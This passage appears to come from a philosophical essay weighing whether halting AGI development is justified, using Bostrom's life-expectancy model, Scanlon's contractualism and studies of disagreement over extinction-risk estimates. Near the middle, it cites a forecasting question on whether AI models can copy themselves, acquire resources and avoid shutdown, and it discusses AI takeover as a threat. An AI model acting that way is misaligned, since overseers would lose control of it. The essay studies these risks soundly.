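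Even that comparison fails with eight billion people instead of three. Thousands of people will die today whether or not anyone halts AGI, so the worst outcome for an individual is the same either way and maximin produces a tie. The parties could break the tie by comparing the next worst-off person, then the next. The rule would then favor the halt, because a catastrophe would cut short everyone's life, not only the lives of those already about to die. But it would favor the halt at any risk of catastrophe, even one in a billion, and however much AGI offered, and few people would accept such a rule for any other technology.

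Years left may not be the right measure of who is badly off, either. If Ruth is 80 and Lin is 10, Ruth has less time left, but Lin has lived far fewer years. Bostrom rejects counting the years someone has already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.

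Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, the parties would care much more about protecting Lin than about saving Ruth, and he agrees that they should then wait significantly longer for AGI. But he doubts the view. People may place little value on extra years in old age only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He concludes that giving priority to the worse off favours launching sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

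### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to considering only people now alive and, for the most part, only their well-being. He cares about future generations himself, and the model leaves that preference out. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. This is a guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, anyone who uses a 97 per cent threshold to calculate on their behalf is overriding what they want.

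In response to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse this narrow view as the whole truth, but considers it one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He also says that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critics' argument is stronger when the question is hypothetical consent, because an actor who asks what people would agree to has to count everything they care about, including what happens after they die.

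Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent before anyone builds superintelligence would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The developers don't have that support. Their lack of it doesn't give the actor permission to stop them, and the actor hasn't asked the world's population either.

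One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested comparing the 97 per cent risk with an offer in which someone kills 97 per cent of humanity for certain and the remaining 3 per cent each live for 1,400 years. The expected years of life are the same, but most people would find the offer monstrous. Yet it seems less bad than the risk in one respect, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

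Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had an equal chance. These distinctions are reasonable, but Harsanyi's party can't draw them. She knows only that she has a 3 per cent chance of a very long life and a 97 per cent chance of death, so she has to treat the two offers alike. If the offers are morally different, her choice isn't enough to show that an act is permissible.

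Others have questioned the model's assumptions about a world with AGI, because a few powerful people might keep the longer lives for themselves or use AI to dominate everyone else in ways worse than death. If only half of humanity received the treatment and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 720 years, and the threshold for expected years would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. Outcomes worse than death could lower the threshold much more, because they would count as less than zero.

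Critics also pointed out that medicine might extend life without AGI, so fewer people would die during a halt. Bostrom agrees, and his paper includes cases where death rates fall before a launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Someone who thought there was a good chance of a cure for ageing within 20 years could accept a much longer halt than his main tables suggest.

### What the parties would still disagree about

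So far the parties have all had the same attitude to risk and the same view of what is valuable, both chosen for them. If they keep their own moral views behind the veil, they may not agree. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014) argue in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* that the veil removes disagreements that come from self-interest but leaves deeper moral ones, which have a different structure behind the veil.

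A party who doesn't know whether he is Ruth or Lin may still believe that human extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths. Another may think it is exactly as bad. A third may believe that nobody should take a risk on behalf of people who haven't accepted it. None of them is protecting his own interests, so hiding their ages and occupations does nothing to resolve their disagreement.

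Muldoon and colleagues propose using consensus models for such disagreements. In a common one, people repeatedly move their opinions towards those of others, according to the weight they give them, until everyone agrees. Suppose AGI would give people 60 years instead of 40, and one party would accept a risk of up to 26 per cent while another would accept only 4. If they give each other equal weight, they settle on a limit of 15 per cent. If the cautious party gives half its weight to the bolder one, who gives a tenth in return, they settle on about 22 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent, they would agree to a permanent halt in the first case and refuse it in the second.

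## Asking who could reasonably reject the halt

A veil of ignorance averages Ruth's losses from a halt with everyone else's. The contractualism of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon would let her object as an old woman with little time left. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if it goes against any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". An actor who adopts this theory has to find out whether anyone had a good enough reason to reject a halt, rather than whether humanity would have agreed to one.

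### How the test works

Scanlon's test applies to principles, which are general rules about what justifies acting in a certain way. Testing one takes five steps.

1. State a principle that would permit the act.
2. Work out what people in each position would have to live with if everyone accepted the principle. Anyone it burdens has a complaint.
3. Do the same for the alternative principles.
4. Compare the complaints one person at a time.
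5. If one person's complaint against the principle is stronger than anyone's complaint against some alternative, that person can reasonably reject the principle.

Complaints rest on generic reasons, meaning what people in a given position usually have reason to want. Ruth objects as an old person, so her private tastes don't matter. Nobody can add other people's complaints to their own. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives the example of choosing between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one person's life. Because each headache is compared with the death separately, the person who would die has the strongest complaint.

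According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a person can object to how a principle treats her, for instance if it assigns burdens by race, and not only to its effect on her lifespan or money. People also have reason to want security. They want strangers to stay out of their homes and want to be confident that this will continue, which is possible only if others accept a principle against entering.

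The test can give a different answer from a vote. The owners of an AI company might never agree to a halt that ruins them, yet have no reasonable objection to it. If 99 per cent of people would accept a halt that puts a severe burden on the remaining 1 per cent, those few may still be able to reasonably reject it.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles. That may avoid Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract, since the argument doesn't require Ruth to have agreed to anything. If a halt is permissible, that is because every objection to it is weaker than someone's objection to the alternatives.

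To escape this way, the actor has to give up the original claim that humanity would have agreed, and claim instead that nobody could reasonably have objected. Surveys are little help in testing this, because they record what people object to, not whether their objections are reasonable. The new claim also concerns only permission, so by itself it gives developers no duty to comply.

### Three principles about AGI

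The actor has to say which principle the halt falls under, and compare that principle with others. Three candidates cover most of the dispute.

- Development: anyone may build AGI if the chance that it kills everyone is no more than 15 per cent.
- Authorised halt: a body that answers to the people affected may halt AGI development everywhere, and must review the halt regularly.
- Lone halt: anyone able to halt AGI development everywhere may do so on their own judgment that it is too dangerous.

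The strongest complaint against the development principle comes from someone it exposes to death without a say. Scanlon's example of a city that has to remove hazardous waste shows why the lack of a say matters. The work releases chemicals that injure anyone who comes close, but the city warns people to stay indoors, and leaving the waste in place would be worse. He thinks nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits this. But people can't avoid the risk from AGI by staying indoors, and a warning wouldn't give them any other way to avoid it.

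The strongest complaint against an authorised halt is that of a patient who dies of a disease that AGI might have cured, and hers is also a complaint about death. An AI researcher who loses her livelihood and perhaps her life's work has a real but weaker complaint, which would be no stronger if a hundred thousand researchers shared it. The body that orders the halt could also compensate the researchers, but not a patient who has died.

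Both the patient and the researcher could object in the same way to a halt imposed by one actor alone. Everyone would also have to live under an actor whom nobody can overrule, and who may be wrong about the danger or may never intend to lift the halt. People have a further complaint if the actor gives no warning. In a variation on the waste example, officials remove the waste in secret because they expect some people to ignore warnings and get hurt. Fewer people get hurt this way, but contractualists say everyone has reason to reject a principle that lets officials hide information because they think the public can't handle it.

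The lone-halt principle also gives less protection than it seems to. Scanlon makes a similar point about a principle that would require people to give up an organ whenever somebody else would gain more years of life from it. A patient who received an organ under that principle couldn't count on keeping it, since someone else might later stand to gain more years from it. A halt imposed by whoever is strongest is just as insecure if it rests on the idea that the strong may act for everyone on their own judgment, because someone stronger could decide that the world needs AGI and end the halt.

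The best argument for a lone halt is that an accountable body may not exist or may act too late. Someone who would die as a result can object to a rule that always forbids lone halts. On Scanlon's account of promises, a person may break a promise to help somebody in serious need, but promises would mean nothing if people could break them whenever a third party would benefit more. A ban on lone halts could likewise have an exception for emergencies, but not for every case in which an actor expects to do more good than harm. The exception would end when the emergency does, as with the unconscious patient.

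People may be entitled to a say in the decision itself. *Numbers without aggregation* (2023) argues that when a rescuer can save only one of two groups, everyone with something at stake has a claim to a say, and the rescuer should do what they would decide if each had an equal vote. This gives some support to an actor who has no time to hold a vote and does what the majority would want.

No body yet has the power to authorise a worldwide halt. Scanlon thinks that where people need a shared norm and have none, everyone should make at least some effort to get one established, and that quietly doing the right thing is not enough. An AI company that stopped its own work without telling anyone would not meet this requirement. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* would count as an effort.

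### How to count a chance of harm

Nobody knows who, if anyone, AGI would kill, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh a complaint about harm that may never happen. In a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, the mine will seriously injure one of the workers, which is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

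If pneumonia counts as 1, the injury counts as 10. On the ex ante view, people compare what each of them can expect under each principle. Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of injury and so a complaint of only 0.1, which means Z may refuse to disarm the mine. On the ex post view, the complaint belongs to whoever ends up injured. Someone certainly will be, and that person has a complaint of 10, so Z must disarm it.

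Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998. This view makes it hard to justify ordinary activities such as driving, because even careful drivers in a large city will eventually kill someone who would have been better off if nobody had driven. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most contractualists, including Scanlon, now accept either the ex ante view or a mixture of the two. Johann Frick, a leading defender of the ex ante view, sets it out in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* replies that the ex ante view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends returning to the ex post view.

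AGI differs from driving because it kills either everyone or, in the toy example, nobody. Curran points out that with a risk of this kind there may never be a victim, so even an ex post complaint must be weaker when the catastrophe is less likely. Complaints against a halt must be adjusted in the same way, since a halt deprives people of extra years only if AGI would have gone well.

Suppose the choice is between a permanent halt and AGI now, which has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add nine years to each life. On the ex ante view, Lin expects 67.15 years with AGI and 70 without it, so her complaint against development is 2.85 years. Ruth expects 14.45 years with AGI and 8 without it, so her complaint against the halt is 6.45 years. On the ex post view, there is a 15 per cent chance that Lin would lose 70 years through development and an 85 per cent chance that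 each person would lose nine years through the halt.

| How complaints count | Strongest complaint against development | Strongest complaint against a halt | Result at 15 per cent risk | Risk above which the halt wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Lin: 2.85 years | Ruth: 6.45 years | Development | 19 per cent |
| Ex post, reduced by the chance of harm | Lin: 10.5 | Anyone: 7.65 | Halt | 11 per cent |
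| Ex post, at full strength | Lin: 70 | Anyone: 9 | Halt | Any risk |

The first two rows give opposite results because on the ex ante view Lin's possible gains cancel most of her possible losses, while on the ex post view the nine years she might have had do not offset her loss if she dies. Counting complaints at full strength leaves out the risk, so the bigger loss always decides the result. If AGI gave everyone 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, this rule would support development even at a 99 per cent risk. The other two rules would support development until the risk reached about 95 per cent or more.

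These calculations give the same result for an authorised halt and a lone one, because people live equally long whoever imposes the halt. The complaint about living under an unaccountable actor favours the authorised halt, because it counts against the lone halt in every row.

A year of life may also matter more to some people than to others. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that a person's reason to want extra years can depend on how badly off she would be without them. If dying in childhood makes someone worse off than dying in old age, Lin's complaint is stronger than her number of years alone would make it, and a lower risk is enough to justify the halt.

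### One dying patient

Ruth has the strongest ex ante complaint against the halt because she has the fewest years left. At a 20 per cent risk, her complaint is 5.6 years and Lin's complaint against development is 6.8, so the halt wins. Vera will die today unless AGI saves her, and thousands of people are in her position every day. Her complaint against the halt is 7.2 years, so adding her reverses the result. A billion more children of Lin's age wouldn't reverse it again, because their complaints can't be added together.

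Many people will find it hard to believe that one patient can outweigh a billion children. Critics of contractualism have the same worry about Z, whose minor illness outweighs a worker's serious injury only because Z knows in advance who will suffer the illness. Vera also knows in advance who will suffer, so her complaint counts at close to full strength.

Some contractualists therefore accept partial aggregation, which lets people combine their complaints if each is nearly as serious as the one they oppose. Lin's 6.8 years are close to Vera's 7.2, so two children would outweigh her. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a theory which starts by justifying principles to each individual can support such a rule. But other patients could combine their complaints too, so the result would depend on how many people were on each side.

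A person may also want nothing from AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, rejects everything that air travel offers and dies when debris falls on him. If Lin wanted none of AGI's medicine, her ex ante complaint at a 15 per cent risk would rise from 2.85 years to 10.5, and the halt would win unless the risk was below about 10 per cent. The usual reply to Jeb is that he benefits from a society where people may pursue their own aims, even if this puts him in slight danger. That reply is plausible for aeroplanes but not for a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, because it assumes that the danger is slight.

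### People who may never be born

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count in Scanlon's contractualist test, because people who never exist have no complaints and the loss of civilisation doesn't happen to a particular person. On her account, the test therefore excludes what many people think is the worst thing about extinction, that it would prevent all later generations from existing.

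On this view, AGI that killed everyone would be a catastrophe for eight billion people, each with a complaint, but the absence of later generations would add no further complaints. Future people still count if they will exist, and *What we owe to future people*, a thesis that applies Scanlon's theory to later generations, includes their complaints. This counts against a permanent halt, because someone born in 2100 who dies of a disease that AGI could have cured has a complaint about the halt, while people who are never born because of extinction have none about development.

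A halt changes who is born, so a future person would probably never have existed without it, which makes it hard to say that the halt harmed her. Some contractualists reply that adopting a principle can show too little respect for future people, whoever they turn out to be.

Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* objects to the assumption that people can't be harmed by never existing. Parfit instead proposed letting living people reject principles for impartial reasons, including concern for how well future lives go. That would give extinction its usual weight, but contractualists may feel it abandons the idea of justifying principles to each person. Scanlon says his theory covers only what people owe to each other, not the whole of morality. So humanity's survival could still be a reason for a halt, though the actor couldn't present it as anybody's complaint.

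Curran uses contractualism to criticise longtermism, the view that in many situations people ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of those in the far future. In one of her cases, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease. The money that would protect them all could instead cure Arthur, who already has it. Protecting the 100 million would save 5,000 lives on average, but on the ex ante view each of them has only a tiny complaint, so the money should go to curing Arthur.

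The ex post view favours the 100 million if they fall ill independently, since about 5,000 of them will die. If they all die or all survive together, the ex post complaints are as weak as the ex ante ones. Curran lists unaligned AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes as risks of this second kind.

Curran's argument is strong against a project that slightly reduces a catastrophic risk, but much weaker against a decisive halt. If the risk is between 10 and 20 per cent and a halt would remove all of it, people alive now have serious complaints about not halting. But nobody can say with any confidence what a halt would do for a person born in 10,000 years. Development might resume after a century and end just as badly. Curran also assumes that the number of future people stays the same, and so leaves out the largest change that extinction would make.

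She admits that her reasoning has an awkward result, since it seems to imply that a government should pay for one man's treatment instead of protecting a city of ten million from a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing everyone there. She suggests that the government could justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because over many years it would almost certainly save somebody.

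An actor might similarly defend a policy of halting every technology that looks dangerous enough. Curran notes that this kind of defence can justify a useless measure merely because the measure is part of a useful programme. The policy as a whole might save lives even if halting AGI saved nobody.

### The charge of circularity

According to a common objection, Scanlon's test is useless because people have to know which acts are wrong before they can apply it. People can reasonably reject any principle that permits wrong acts, so they need to know whether the acts it permits are wrong, and anyone who already knows that doesn't need the test.

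Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible complaint. A complaint has to describe something that happens to a person, and whether an act is wrong depends on how such complaints compare. Scanlon adds that "reasonable" here refers to what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations, and is not a moral word. In the same way, it is reasonable to believe what the available evidence supports. He agrees that choosing the range involves a moral judgment, since everyone's similar reasons must count equally, but he doesn't think this makes the test circular.

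The reply limits the arguments each side can make about AGI. A developer can't reject a halt by simply claiming that companies have a right to do research, and the actor can't reject development by simply claiming that nobody has a right to gamble with other people's lives. Each has to explain what somebody would lose without the right. For the developer, this might be the freedom to plan a career without fearing that a stranger will end it.

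People can restate complaints about an "unaccountable" actor in plain terms, though the complaints may look like disguised moral verdicts. If the halt causes a recession or lasts too long, nobody can make the actor end it. People then have less control over their lives, and almost everyone has reason to want that control.

The strength of such a complaint is harder to judge. Years of life can at least be counted on both sides, but there is no obvious way to weigh a year of life against a year under a ruler whom nobody can remove. Scanlon concedes that judgments about whether reasons are sufficient can be complicated, and that this makes his theory less clear and perhaps less explanatory. Two people could apply the test honestly and still disagree about a lone halt because they value freedom differently.

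### When someone can reject every principle

The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts that there is always a principle that everyone must accept. In a world with extreme poverty, he argues, any principle of aid will either require too much of the rich or give too little to the poor, so somebody can reasonably reject it. AGI seems to raise the same problem, since Lin can object to development, Vera to a halt, and almost everyone to a lone actor.

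If an actor could stop AGI but stands by while it kills everyone, the victims also have a complaint against any principle that permits standing by. Scanlon thinks people must prevent something very bad if they can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. But this rule doesn't settle whether the actor must impose a halt, because patients and researchers, rather than the actor, would bear most of the burden.

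If somebody could reasonably reject every possible set of principles, Scanlon's formula, read literally, would not make any act wrong. The actor would be free to halt AGI, but developers would be equally free to build it and to fight back.

Contractualists reply that someone can have a complaint against a principle without being able to reasonably reject it. Scanlon says it is unreasonable to reject a principle for the burden it puts on you "when every alternative principle would impose a much greater burden on others". So contractualists look for the principle with the weakest complaint against it.

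Measured against the five-year negotiated pause, Lin's complaint against the race at 20 per cent risk is 12.8 years, and Ruth's against a permanent halt is 8.5. Vera does best with the race and loses 7.2 years under either the pause or the permanent halt. Although she would lose everything she has left under the pause, she can't reasonably reject it, because her complaint is the strongest against the pause and is still weaker than the strongest complaint against either of the other options.

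The reply is weaker if the pause isn't available. At a 20 per cent risk, Lin's 6.8 years and Vera's 7.2 are too close for either burden to be "much greater". If "much greater" means at least twice as great, neither Lin nor Vera clearly has to give way at any risk between about 16 and 28 per cent.

Contractualists sometimes break a tie between equally strong complaints by counting people. If five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and only one group can be saved, the lone swimmer's complaint balances that of one of the five, and the complaints of the other four break the tie. This would favour the halt if, as seems likely, more people are in Lin's position than in Vera's. But Lin's and Vera's complaints are only roughly equal, and it isn't clear that counting people can settle a near tie. Scanlon accepts that some questions about reasons, and therefore some moral questions,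 may have no definite answer.

### Complaints about a disputed risk

Lin has a serious ex ante complaint against development if the risk is 20 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent, so whether she can reasonably reject the development principle may depend on a risk estimate that experts dispute.

One option is to use the objective risk. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should weaken as the objective chance of harm falls, however likely the harm seems on someone's evidence. Once a coin has landed out of sight, the objective chance of heads is either 0 or 100 per cent, even though it is reasonable to be 50 per cent confident of heads. The same could be true of a finished AGI if its design already determines whether it will kill everyone. Lin's complaint would then be either overwhelming or worthless, and nobody could know which before the launch.

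On Scanlon's account of reasonable belief, a person should instead believe what the information available to her supports. Someone who fears that a chess program will kill everyone therefore has no reasonable complaint against it. Lin's fear of AGI is different, because scientists such as Hinton share it. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many, though perhaps not all, public-health cases under any interpretation of probability. This helps with what a 15 per cent risk means, but not with whether 15 per cent is the right figure.

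A Scanlonian has another reply that doesn't depend on knowing the right figure. Since the test concerns principles, Lin can ask who would decide that the risk was 15 per cent or less. If developers decide, the most optimistic will go ahead first. Lin has reason to reject a principle that makes her life depend on their optimism, even if their estimate turns out to be correct. Under the lone-halt principle, the most frightened actor able to impose a halt will act first, and Vera can likewise object to her life depending on that actor's fear. An authorised halt at least lets both of them see the estimate and challenge it before it binds them.

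## Handling disagreement about the probability of catastrophe

Lin and Vera could challenge the risk estimate behind an authorised halt, but someone still has to make that estimate. Two people who want exactly the same things can disagree about a halt because one thinks a catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is very unlikely. The actor therefore has to specify which probability the parties use, or how to combine different probabilities into one.

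### How far apart the estimates are

Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is one scientist's estimate, and larger groups have given figures well above and below it. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Kestin and Soares put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026.

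*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). The participants had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
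|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5 per cent |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50 per cent before the talk, 70 per cent after |

Some of this spread comes from the questions, which covered different outcomes. If AI took control of the world but kept eight billion people alive and healthy, that would count as disempowerment but not extinction. The researchers also answered more than two years before the Harvard audience, and AI improved a great deal in between.

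The actor also needs an estimate of the risk if nobody halts AGI. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to step in, and that figure is of little use for estimating the risk if they don't. To avoid this problem, Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their figures are a poor guide to what most people think, though, because the respondents had chosen to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

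### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the study recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

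The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

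The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement.

1. The two groups didn't understand each other. The evidence counts moderately against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030. This explains little. Even the best questions about the near future would remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement.
3. They expected different things in the long run. There is substantial evidence for this. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.
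4. They saw the world differently in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic who expects most of the danger to come after 2100 has little reason to accept a ten-year halt now but might accept a permanent one. Ruth, Omar and Lin will all be dead by then, so the later danger is a reason for a permanent halt only if the parties include future people or care about them.

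Researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", or questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The best one for reducing disagreement is whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

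The researchers measured the effect on a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR's answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 per cent while Blake's hardly moves, so the gap between them widens. If the answer is no, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4 per cent. Their combined forecasts give a yes about a 22 per cent chance, so on average the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

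Most of the convergence depends on the crux resolving "no", which cannot happen before 31 December 2030. As of late 2026, that is about four years away. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one condition for a "yes" is much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. AI models could satisfy some of the conditions years before they satisfy all of them, which would give both sides evidence to cite.

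The study was a modest form of idealisation, in which real people corrected misunderstandings and reasoned together, but they still didn't reach similar probabilities. Eight weeks is a short time to reconsider a view of the world, so the study can't show that longer reflection would also fail. The problem also arises outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24 per cent reported no shift and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

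For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were AI safety researchers. People may change their estimates only when someone they trust does, so anyone who imagines humanity reasoning together about a halt has to decide who talks to whom.

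### What the two sides disagree about

More discussion probably wouldn't help if the two sides had different values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) looks for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It uses several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compares optimists with pessimists.

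*Why They Disagree* found 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk whose conclusions contradicted each other. Within a typical pair, 40.1 per cent of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 25.7 per cent forecasts, 19.0 per cent present facts and only 11.1 per cent values. An earlier version of the paper attributed the dispute to causal premises alone, but a revision dated September 2026 also attributes much of it to forecasts.

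Two of the guests were Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

These results are of limited use to the actor. Better information can resolve disagreements about causes and forecasts, but parties with full information would know whether AGI was going to kill everyone and would not need a probability. The actor doesn't know whether it will, and so can't know what they would say. The specification therefore has to limit the parties to the evidence available now, and people who have that evidence still disagree.

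The finding about values is also limited, because two podcast guests could, like Ruth and Lin, agree that extinction is unacceptable and still differ about how much risk of extinction is worth taking for a longer life. The guests are not a representative group, and language models may miss values that speakers never mention, although Koçak and colleagues tried to recover them.

Even if the parties get only the information available now, the way they receive it may affect their estimates. At the Harvard event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. Among the 89 audience members who gave estimates both before and after, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and nobody in that group lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts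 raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic speak, and Soares, the speaker, was one of its two authors. Some people may also have felt they ought to report more concern after the talk. Still, newcomers moved by about 12 percentage points in an hour, while the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration moved by 0.02 points in eight weeks. Most people are newcomers, so an actor who imagines informing them could get a high estimate by imagining that Soares speaks first, and perhaps a low one by imagining that LeCun does.

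### Whether ideal reasoners could still disagree

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that perfectly rational people could not knowingly disagree about the risk. It uses the idea of a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing any evidence. Rational people update that probability as evidence comes in.

Suppose Omar and Lin both start with a 10 per cent probability that a certain AGI is dangerous. Each runs a separate test, which raises an alarm for 60 per cent of dangerous systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. Lin's test raises an alarm, so her estimate rises to 25 per cent. Omar's doesn't, so his falls to about 5 per cent. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other's test showed, and both arrive at about 14 per cent.

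Aumann's theorem also covers much more complicated evidence. It requires the two people's estimates to be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The proof starts by assuming that they still disagree.

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Lin's estimate is 20 per cent and Omar's is 10.
2. Lin's private evidence could take various forms consistent with what is common knowledge. Her estimate must be 20 per cent in every case, or it wouldn't be common knowledge.
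3. So if Lin forgot her private evidence and kept only the common knowledge, she would still say 20 per cent, because the average of many 20s is 20.
4. By the same reasoning, Omar would still say 10 per cent.
5. But they would then have the same prior and the same information, so they would have to give the same estimate. The assumption that they disagree must be false.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates and still disagreed. Either they weren't perfectly rational, or their estimates weren't fully common knowledge, or they had different priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and notes that people's honest estimates can be hard to make common knowledge. An actor can remove the practical difficulties by stipulating that the parties are perfectly rational and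 honest, but stipulating that they share a prior is much harder to defend.

The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality governs how people respond to evidence but doesn't require them to start from the same prior. On this view, a sceptic who expects the world to change slowly and a concerned researcher who expects a more intelligent species to replace a less intelligent one could both be rational. If their priors are far enough apart, they may still disagree after seeing all the evidence available in 2026.

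Robin Hanson, another economist, replied in effect that people also have to consider where their priors came from. Suppose a sister and brother learn that she is more optimistic than he is only because of a random difference in their genes. She has no reason to think her genes made her prior more accurate than his, so she can't reasonably keep it just because it is hers. In Hanson's account, rational people can have different priors only if they also disagree about how those priors arose.

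Both sides of the AI debate could claim that their priors have a good origin, superforecasters because they have practised on questions with known answers, and safety researchers because they have studied AI itself. But neither group's forecasting record so far gives its claim much support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Hanson's argument therefore gives both sides a reason to move towards each other's estimates, though accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over eighty.

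Requiring the parties to share a prior doesn't determine which prior they should share. They may all agree to a halt if the actor gives them the concerned group's prior, and may all refuse if they get the sceptics' prior. The choice of prior then decides the question that the parties were supposed to answer.

### Turning many estimates into one

The actor could instead let the parties keep their different probabilities and pool them into one. The simplest method is to average them. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 20 and 0.12 per cent, which average about 10 per cent.

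Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.017, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

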